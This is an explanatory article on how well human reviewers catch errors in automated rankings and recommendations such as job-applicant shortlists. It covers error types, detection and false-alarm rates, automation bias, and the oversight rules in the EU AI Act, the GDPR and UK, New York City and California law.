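# Whether humans catch errors when reviewing automated rankings or recommendations

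## What counts as an error in an automated ranking

An automated ranking is a list of people or items that software has sorted by score, usually so that someone with limited time can start at the top. Universities rank candidates for admission this way, and employers rank job applicants. More than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). A fingerprint or face search similarly returns a candidate list, which shows possible matches in order of resemblance. Other systems produce a recommendation, which is one proposed action, category or option for one case, such as "reject" or "high risk".

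Often a person, the reviewer, must look at the output before it affects anyone. This required step is the review gate. The reviewer may accept the output or depart from it, and any departure is an override, whether or not it improves the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight can matter most at this stage because a human can still step in before the output takes effect.

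Whether reviewers catch errors depends partly on what counts as an error. In principle, an error in a recommendation is fairly simple to define, since it means the system proposed the wrong option. A ranking can be wrong in more ways, some of which are hard for the reviewer to see.

### From 200 applications to a shortlist of 20

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer has time to consider 20 of them. The software turns each application into features, such as years of experience, qualifications or the wording of the CV. It uses these to compute a score for each applicant, sorts the applicants by score, and shows the employer the top 20. In *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021) distinguish between scoring formulas that a person writes (in their university example, school grades plus two test results) and those that an algorithm learns from earlier cases with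 known scores. A learned formula can reflect accidental patterns in those cases. For example, if every man in the training examples ranks above every woman, the algorithm may give sex a heavy weight.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter that runs on a national platform for academic vacancies. The software removes names and contact details, then converts each CV and the job posting into lists of 384 numbers that represent their content. At first, it scores each CV on how closely its numbers match the posting's and on a measure of shared keywords. Once a committee member has labelled three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the software also trains a small statistical model on those labels. The resulting score runs from 0 to 100, and the software re-sorts the list after every new label.

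The cutoff in a ranking is the position below which nobody normally looks, and the applicants above it form the shortlist. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately built their tool without a cutoff. It gives the committee a reading order, but the committee still reads every CV and makes every decision. Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring-software vendor, Pymetrics, whose tool did have one. Its models scored applicants from 0 to 1 based on how they played a set of online games, and in the standard version a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a person was unlikely to consider applicants who scored below 0.5.

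A cutoff score and a cutoff rank work differently. With a cutoff score of 0.5, each applicant passes or fails independently, so the output is effectively a separate recommendation for each applicant. When the cutoff is 20th place, each applicant's result depends on everyone else's, which Zehlike and colleagues say separates ranking from classification. A reviewer can reverse a recommendation without affecting other cases, but adding someone to a full shortlist of 20 means removing someone else. Correcting a ranking therefore requires comparing applicants as well as judging each one.

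Errors in a ranking may start before the sorting. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes recruitment as a sequence in which software interprets the job requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, filters the pool and then orders a shortlist. An error at an early stage limits what later stages can recover. For example, a garbled scan or a rare job title can keep a qualified person out of the pool, and improving the ordering will not bring that person back.

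### The kinds of error

Suppose that exactly 20 of the 200 applicants are suitable and that the system's shortlist contains 15 of them. The other five people on the shortlist are unsuitable, and five suitable applicants are ranked below the cutoff.

The reviewer can spot the five unsuitable applicants, who take up the employer's time and may lead to a bad hire, because their files are on the shortlist. The five suitable applicants below the cutoff are no longer being considered, and the shortlist contains no sign of them. The two numbers match because each unsuitable applicant on a list of fixed length takes a place that a suitable one could have had. They no longer match if there are more suitable applicants than places. With 30 suitable applicants, even a flawless ranking would leave out ten because there are only 20 places, and it would be odd to call those ten errors.

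A suitable applicant can also land on the shortlist but too low, such as 19th when second would be fair. How much this matters depends on how the shortlist is used. If all 20 people get an interview, it may matter very little. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) points out that employers often ignore the order of applicants picked for interview, because the interview mostly decides the outcome. If the reviewer reads from the top and tires, or stops after finding three good people, the order matters a great deal.

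Zehlike and colleagues give two formulas that show the difference. One adds up the scores of everybody above the cutoff. The other first divides each score by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the person's rank, so that a high score counts for less further down. In their example the top four applicants score 14, 12, 11 and 10, which gives a plain sum of 47 and a discounted sum of 31.4. Swapping the first and fourth applicants leaves the plain sum at 47 but lowers the discounted sum to 29.1, so the swap is an error only by the second measure.

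A ranking can also disadvantage a group even when no single placement looks wrong. Bommasani and colleagues measured this with a test from guidance by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The test divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 signals a possible problem if the gap is also statistically significant. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 13 men and seven women are shortlisted. The ratio is 7% over 13%, or 0.54, but with only 20 places the gap is not statistically significant. The split would have to reach 15 to five to be significant. A reviewer who sees one shortlist may therefore be unable to tell whether the system is skewed or the result is due to chance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly assigns the monitoring of group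 fairness to a level of oversight that works with data from many decisions.

### Errors with no agreed answer

Some of these errors can be checked against a definite right answer. An applicant either holds the required licence or doesn't, and the person who left a fingerprint is either on the candidate list or not. Suitability for a job is less clear-cut. Zhao and Wei warn against treating human agreement as the truth, since recruiters disagree with each other, employers leave their criteria vague, and human judgments can carry old inequities. Two applicants may also be equally good, but a ranking without ties has to put one higher, and readers will tend to assume that the higher one is better.

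Even a clear criterion settles the order only for people who accept it. Zehlike and colleagues rank the same eight university applicants by test scores and grades, by predicted success in science subjects, and by predicted success in the humanities. One applicant comes first on test scores and grades, ties for first in science, and ties for last in the humanities. None of these places can be called an error until the university says what it is selecting for.

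Group disadvantage makes this difficulty more acute. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use "error" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and they point out that nobody can detect unfairness without first choosing a standard for it. In the example from Zehlike and colleagues, half of the eight applicants are women but only one woman is in the top four. Replacing a man who scored 10 with a woman who scored 8 would make the top four proportional. Someone who believes the scores measure ability accurately will think this swap makes a good ranking worse, while someone who believes that differences between groups come from biased schools and tests will think it corrects an error. Any count of how often reviewers are right therefore depends on which belief is adopted.

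### The steps between an error and its correction

Where there is an agreed error, a reviewer has to get through three steps to correct it: examine the case, notice that something is wrong, and change the outcome. The chance of a correction is the product of the chances at each step:

P(corrected) = P(examined) × P(noticed, if examined) × P(changed, if noticed)

Suppose a reviewer has a 0.9 chance of examining an unsuitable applicant on the shortlist, a 0.6 chance of noticing the error if they examine the case, and a 0.8 chance of changing it if they notice. The chance that the error is changed is the product of these values, 0.43. Out of 100 such errors, the reviewer would examine 90, notice 54 and change about 43, so more than half would get through even though the reviewer succeeds at each step more often than not. Examining every case would raise the product only to 0.48, while noticing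 every error in the cases examined would raise it to 0.72.

If a suitable applicant is ranked 140th, below a cutoff that nobody looks past, P(examined) is zero, and so is the product, however careful the reviewer is. Training, more time per file or a better explanation of the score would not help, because they affect only the later steps. A reviewer who removes someone from the shortlist and fills the gap with the applicant in 21st place may partly repair the shortlist by luck, but this requires looking one place past the cutoff.

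Other fields divide the problem in much the same way. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a classic eye-tracking scheme from radiology. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer but still does not respond. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into whether the information is available, whether the overseer detects it and whether they interpret it correctly. They consider separately whether the overseer can act.

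That last question is a separate step because people who notice an error may not act on it. The EDPS observes that people may leave an output unchanged because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. People also examine some items more closely than others, depending on their position. The formula also depends on the change being a good one. A reviewer who replaces one unsuitable applicant with another has overridden the ranking without correcting the error.

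### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them, so a fair account has to include the outputs that were right to begin with. For example, a reviewer might remove two of the five unsuitable applicants and one of the 15 suitable ones from the shortlist of 20, and leave the three places empty.

| | Reviewer changes the output | Reviewer leaves the output |
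|---|---|---|
| Output was wrong | 2 (errors corrected) | 3 (errors missed) |
| Output was right | 1 (wrong override) | 14 (correct outputs kept) |

The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, here two out of five, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, here one out of 15, or about 7%. Both rates depend on which cases go into the table, so an employer could truthfully report different figures for the same review. Including all 200 applicants adds five errors, the suitable people below the cutoff, and the detection rate drops to two out of ten, or 20%. The false alarm rate drops to about 0.5%, because the table now also includes 175 people whom the system was right to leave out and the reviewer never saw.

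The rate at which reviewers catch errors and the rate at which they leave correct output alone mean little separately. A reviewer who rejected everyone on a shortlist would catch every unsuitable applicant but also reject every suitable one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, concludes that such tests must count both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone.

 

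A test that rewards only the catching of errors rewards plain suspicion.

The false alarm rate at which reviewers start to do more harm than good also depends on the quality of the system. Suppose a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, and reviewers detect 43% of errors. When a quarter of the outputs are wrong, as on the shortlist above, reviewers do more good than harm if their false alarm rate is below about 14%. When only 5% are wrong, the limit falls to about 2.3%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. A reviewer who helps with a poor system can therefore do net harm with a better one, even if their detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

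Langer and colleagues borrow two terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signal from noise, and these help explain why the rates change. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence. A warning to be stricter may affect only response bias, in which case the detection rate and the false alarm rate both rise. Only better sensitivity can raise detection without more false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines its terms differently. There, a "hit" means accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice, so a high false alarm rate is a sign that reviewers override too little.

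### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two forms, in which people either overlook problems that the system fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. The EU's AI Act, quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), describes the bias more loosely as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", a phrase that does not mention contrary evidence.

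The opposite mistake is to reject good automated advice, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists some possible causes: people overrate their own abilities, remember the machine's past mistakes, cannot see how it works, or were already uneasy about automation. Under-reliance raises the false alarm rate, while automation bias lowers the detection rate. The same reviewer can show both, accepting a wrong score for one applicant and rejecting a correct score for the next. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

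A reviewer can miss an error without showing automation bias. If nothing in the file contradicts the score, it is sensible to follow a system that is usually right, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The case is harder when an applicant is wrongly ranked 140th and the reviewer never opens the file. The reviewer could have opened it and seen the evidence, but if the employer asked for a check of only the top 20, the fault lies with the employer's choice of cutoff.

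## What European Union law requires of human reviewers

Two European Union laws are relevant to human review of automated rankings. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm, and its Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone. Neither law specifies how far down a ranked list a reviewer must read.

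The AI Act splits most duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. When an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The reviewer usually works for the deployer, and Article 14 puts no duty on the reviewer personally.

### When a ranking is high-risk

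Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside safety checks. Others qualify because their intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists specific uses in eight areas. Those uses include selecting job applicants, deciding on university admissions, assessing claims to public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness.

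The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, apply the list to many examples. In one, a tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives recruiters a shortlist, such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review, override or add to the shortlist, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, an employment agency's software ranks jobseekers for each vacancy, and caseworkers may rely on it heavily because they have so many applications to handle.

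The draft also describes a background check that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. An employer with many applicants may move the "high risk" ones down the queue, or drop them before a caseworker opens their files. The European Commission accepts that human review is formally part of the process, but finds that in practice the risk label heavily influences who advances.

Under the draft, the tool stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives the system, and a reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if adding a reviewer ended the high-risk status, it would also end the legal duty to make the review work. The classification is the same whether recruiters catch nearly every error or approve every list unread.

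A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. Ranking applicants does not fit any of these well. Improving or auditing someone's work requires a completed human decision, and a ranking normally comes before one. The European Commission also considers that assigning a score or rank goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that a specific evaluation of a case is too influential to count as preparation. Software that files CVs in a searchable database can qualify, as can software that checks a professional licence against an official register.

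Under a separate rule, a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. Scoring an applicant's suitability is profiling, so the ranking stays high-risk even if it fits one of the four descriptions. By contrast, in the Commission's example, a customs tool that assesses which shipments may break import rules does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

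The Commission assesses linked components together. A program that only converts CVs into structured data might be exempt on its own, but if its output feeds a ranking, the two normally count as one high-risk system. Otherwise, the oversight duties would begin only after the conversion step, when a garbled scan could already have removed a suitable applicant.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can later overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the claim in advance, and that Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems. They note that the exemption for detecting deviations from past decisions depends on "proper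 human review" without defining it. The Commission's draft, published ten months later, partly answers them. It says a proper review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and must consider the material behind the original human assessment as well as the system's output. It does not explain how anyone would verify this.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted it by early December. The draft covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

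### What Article 14 requires of a ranking tool

Judging by the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Article 14. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For instance, a company that sells its ranking as an order in which to read job applications could probably foresee that a busy employer will read only the first twenty and reject the rest.

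Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a ranking tool might add a button that opens random files from below the cutoff, or instruct the employer to read a set number of such files each week. Neither these measures nor cutoffs appear in the article.

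The fourth paragraph, the most detailed, requires the system to enable reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. For a ranking, reviewers would presumably need to know what the score measures, which past cases the model learned from and what kinds of CV it handles badly. A tool that displays nothing but its shortlist arguably fails the monitoring requirement, because a reviewer who sees only 20 names cannot notice that the software has put every applicant with a foreign degree below 100th place.

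Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act stresses this for systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which describes a ranking tool whose output a person reviews before a decision is made.

Reviewers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the cutoff falls between the applicants in 20th and 21st place, who scored 81 and 80, and scores are accurate only to within five points. The cutoff then separates two people whose scores don't reliably differ. A reviewer needs to see the scores and their margin of error, not just the ranks, to work this out.

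Reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. With a single recommendation, the reviewer can simply choose "accept" where the system proposed "reject". With a ranking, this could mean setting the list aside and reading all 200 files, ignoring one applicant's score, moving someone up from 140th place, or inviting an applicant the employer has already rejected. Several of these are possible only if the tool shows the reviewer applicants below the cutoff. If the software emails rejections as soon as it sorts the list, the reviewer can only try to reverse them.

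Finally, reviewers must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A safe state is easier to picture for the pump than for a ranking. If the software stops after scoring half of the applications, the other half should not count as rejected, so a safe state might mean holding every pending rejection for a person to review. AESIA also suggests that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance it needs. On that principle, an employer with too many applications for anyone to read would need stronger checks elsewhere.

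The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on CCTV with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

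Requiring two confirmations protects against a false match if the second reviewer catches what the first one misses. It does less to protect against a missed match. If the person in the footage is in the database but not on the candidate list, both reviewers can correctly reject every candidate and still leave the system's error uncorrected.

### Who has to do what

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority affects whether a reviewer who notices an error can change the outcome. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to open the files.

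| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight, Article 14(1) | Designs the system to allow it | No express duty in this paragraph |
| Oversight measures, Article 14(3) | Builds them in or specifies them | Carries out those that the provider specifies for it |
| Understanding, interpreting, overriding, stopping, Article 14(4) | Supplies a system that makes these possible | No express duty in this paragraph |
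| Awareness of automation bias, Article 14(4)(b) | Must enable it | No express duty in this paragraph |
| Choice of reviewers, Article 26(2) | No express duty in this paragraph | Assigns competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Two-person check, Article 14(5) | Provides for it in the oversight measures | Waits for both confirmations before acting |

Only the provider has an explicit duty about automation bias, and this division of duties fits the problem poorly. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the bias occurs on the deployer's premises, as do many of its likely causes, including workload, tiredness, training and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, so it can put a warning above every shortlist, but it cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 300 shortlists a day.

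Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes, because Article 14 should guide what counts as "necessary" training and support under Article 26. This reading seems sensible, but it is only an interpretation, and neither article yet applies to the uses in Annex III.

### The delay and the missing standard

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave the change its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. For AI in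 regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

Some ranking tools may stay outside the AI Act. The European Commission notes in its draft that a system already on the market before 2 August 2026 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The delay was partly due to a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

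The planned standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute published the English version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft's table of contents lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also has headings for overload, the independence of people who check biometric matches, and "Testing for automation bias".

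### Catching errors, or being able to catch them

Suppose two employers use the same ranking tool, and both train their reviewers, give them clear instructions and let them change any result. The first employer's reviewers correct eight errors in ten, and the second's correct one in ten. The Act does not make clear whether anybody has broken the law in the second case.

Most of the wording in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act suggests that reviewers aren't required to catch errors. People "can" oversee the system, and they must be "enabled" to understand, interpret and override it when it reaches the deployer. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but the article doesn't ask them to resist it. Even its strictest rule, which requires two people to confirm a biometric match, doesn't require them to be right.

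Laux and Ruschemeier reject this narrow reading. They argue that effectiveness is the legal standard because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that a duty to make people aware of a bias means little if nobody assesses whether they became aware. They see a considerable risk that providers will otherwise treat a simple notice as enough. In their view, automation bias among reviewers could be evidence that the provider or the deployer failed in its duty. The second employer's results would then be evidence against that employer, but would not prove a breach on their own.

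The word "effectively" supports their reading, and it would be strange if a warning that changed nobody's behaviour were enough. But neither their reading nor Article 14 sets a minimum detection rate. At most, the text seems to require proportionate measures that work, which would still leave a large share of errors uncorrected in many lawful systems.

Enforcing even this duty would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely shows a bias, since a reviewer can miss an error for many reasons. Showing a pattern takes many decisions, and recreating the review as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of the review and its records. Time stamps could help. If a recruiter approved 100 shortlists at four seconds each, an expert could say with some confidence that the recruiter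 did not read the files. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* noted in 2025 that standards for testing compliance were still being developed.

A court would also need to know what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example in which a provider promises to keep the ratio between groups' selection rates at 80% or more. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The ratio is 75%, which misses the target, but interviewing one more woman would have brought it to 100%. The employer may reasonably decide that the selection was fair. Its reviewers are not bound by the provider's formula, because they have to protect the applicants' rights under EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. A reviewer who accepted the list might therefore have missed an error or been right.

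Article 14 singles out automation bias and does not mention the opposite mistake, in which reviewers reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage too much correction, for instance by displaying warnings that their results may be wrong. This would raise the detection rate, but probably the false alarm rate as well. They suggest that the legislators may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes that hand power to a machine. But an applicant who loses an interview because a reviewer wrongly overrode a correct ranking is no better off than one whom the software ranked too low, and the article's stated aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights would seem to cover both.

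Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act would have done better to counter every cognitive bias in human oversight, and they note that Article 14 could refer to the current state of research. Because they think an amendment is unlikely soon, they propose that the harmonised standards, which were still being drafted, refer to research on how people work with AI. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that the standards bodies would want to require something so costly. They may have been too pessimistic, since prEN 18229-3 has a heading on testing. If the final standard requires such tests, providers that rely on it will need evidence of how reviewers behave, and an on-screen warning will not be enough.

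### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has consented to it.

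The Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank draws strongly on the score, even though the bank makes the final decision on the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to meet their payments. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the ruling applies even when the person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise, because the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan.

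The EU's data protection authorities had suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that it may not. A provider and an employer could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act, with well-trained reviewers who know about automation bias, and still produce an automated decision under the GDPR if those reviewers nearly always follow the score. The GDPR also covers simpler systems. SCHUFA's scoring is probably too simple to be an AI system under the Act, as may be a ranking that adds up points by a fixed formula.

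The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to the employer with 200 applicants. Even without the ruling, Article 22 may cover the 180 people below the cutoff, since no person considered their applications before the employer rejected them. For the 20 on the shortlist, whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the recruiter draws on the ranking, which is hard to establish from outside. A recruiter who follows the ranking 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or may be reading every file and finding that the software is usually right.

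Article 22 may also become less strict. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate package on data law, rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

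## What British and North American rules require

At the employer with 200 applicants described earlier, a recruiter reads the 20 applications that the software ranked highest and rejects the other 180 unread. In the UK, New York City and California, the main rules on automated decisions may not apply if a person is involved enough, so it matters a lot whether this reading counts as enough involvement. It matters less under Colorado's 2024 AI law and Canada's directive for federal departments, which also cover software that only assists a person.

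### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 and its short list of exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, now permits most significant decisions by software alone if the employer provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

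The safeguards apply to a significant decision if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. The same section has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, which requires only that a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A recruiter with a working override button would pass that weaker test without opening any files, but employers have to show more than that.

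The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained how much more in draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change
- have the authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic and limitations
- take into account the data behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person, so the ICO does not accept spot checks. An employer that opened ten random files from below the cutoff might discover that the software mishandles foreign degrees, but the other 170 rejections would still be solely automated. The ICO also says that employers should record how the reviewer was involved.

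A chapter of the ICO's report on hiring, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a case very close to the recruiter's. A tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. On that reasoning, only the recruiter's 20 decisions about the shortlist can count as human, and the 180 rejections are solely automated.

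The ICO says that designing or configuring a system is not meaningful involvement, which weakens any argument by the employer that a person chose the cutoff. The ICO does accept that software may apply a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop takes, without making a decision itself. Rejecting everyone who lacks a required licence might count as applying such a rule. A person also sets the rule "reject everyone below 20th place", but applying it depends on the software's evaluation of each applicant.

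The employer can therefore either have someone properly consider all 200 applicants, or accept that software rejects 180 of them and give those people the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Under the second option, human review comes after the rejection and only for applicants who ask. Applicants may be good at spotting some errors, such as a missing qualification, because they know their own history, but they can't know whether they were better than the person in 20th place.

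Many employers seem to have misjudged whether their recruitment decisions were solely automated. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to use automated recruitment tools (*Introduction* to the same report). Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated ones. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO had picked the employers partly from vendors' case studies and from privacy notices that hinted at automation, so the proportion, 16 out of 37, is a poor guide to employers in general. The summary, *Recruitment rewired*, states that this was voluntary engagement and not an audit.

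The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on the subject. Courts will have to take that code into account, which would give the test more force than guidance can.

### New York City and the weight of the score

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which expressly includes rankings. An employer meets the definition if it does any one of these things:

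- relies on the output alone, with no other factors considered
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The recruiter's 180 rejections fit the first description because rank alone decided them. That remains true even though a person later chooses among the remaining 20. In the department's example, an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs early in the process still needs an audit.

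Suppose instead that the recruiter reads all 200 files and combines the software's score with experience and a writing test. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, it does not, because the score no longer outweighs any other criterion. How carefully the recruiter reads the files makes no difference to whether the law applies. The rules do not require the employer to document the weights, which may exist only in the recruiter's head.

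The law requires a covered employer to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but it does not require a human reviewer. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, though the employer does not have to offer one.

The audit compares selection rates between groups, using the same ratio as the federal test described earlier. The rules set no minimum ratio, and one worked example includes a figure of 0.47. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss disparities at the top of a list. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the recruiter considers only the top 20, and those are 15 men and five women, the ratio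 at that cutoff is 0.33.

### How well the city enforced its law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city had received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones, according to a vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. If all 17 were genuine, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them at best. The city has committed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY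 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The audit examined the city's enforcement, not whether recruiters catch errors. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their recruiters gave the score too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt has nothing to publish.

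### California's three conditions

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, after the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology. That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring.

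A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The definition of involvement quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025) says the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions roughly match the steps needed to correct an error, except that none requires the reviewer to notice the error.

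The recruiter may well meet all three conditions for the top 20 applicants. For the other 180, the second condition looks impossible to meet, because their CVs are relevant and nobody read them. An employer might reply that the recruiter made only one decision, about whom to interview, after studying the ranking and 20 files. The quoted definition does not specify whether to count decisions by vacancy or by applicant. Counting by applicant seems the better reading because this privacy law gives rights to individuals, and the ICO counts this way under the similar British test.

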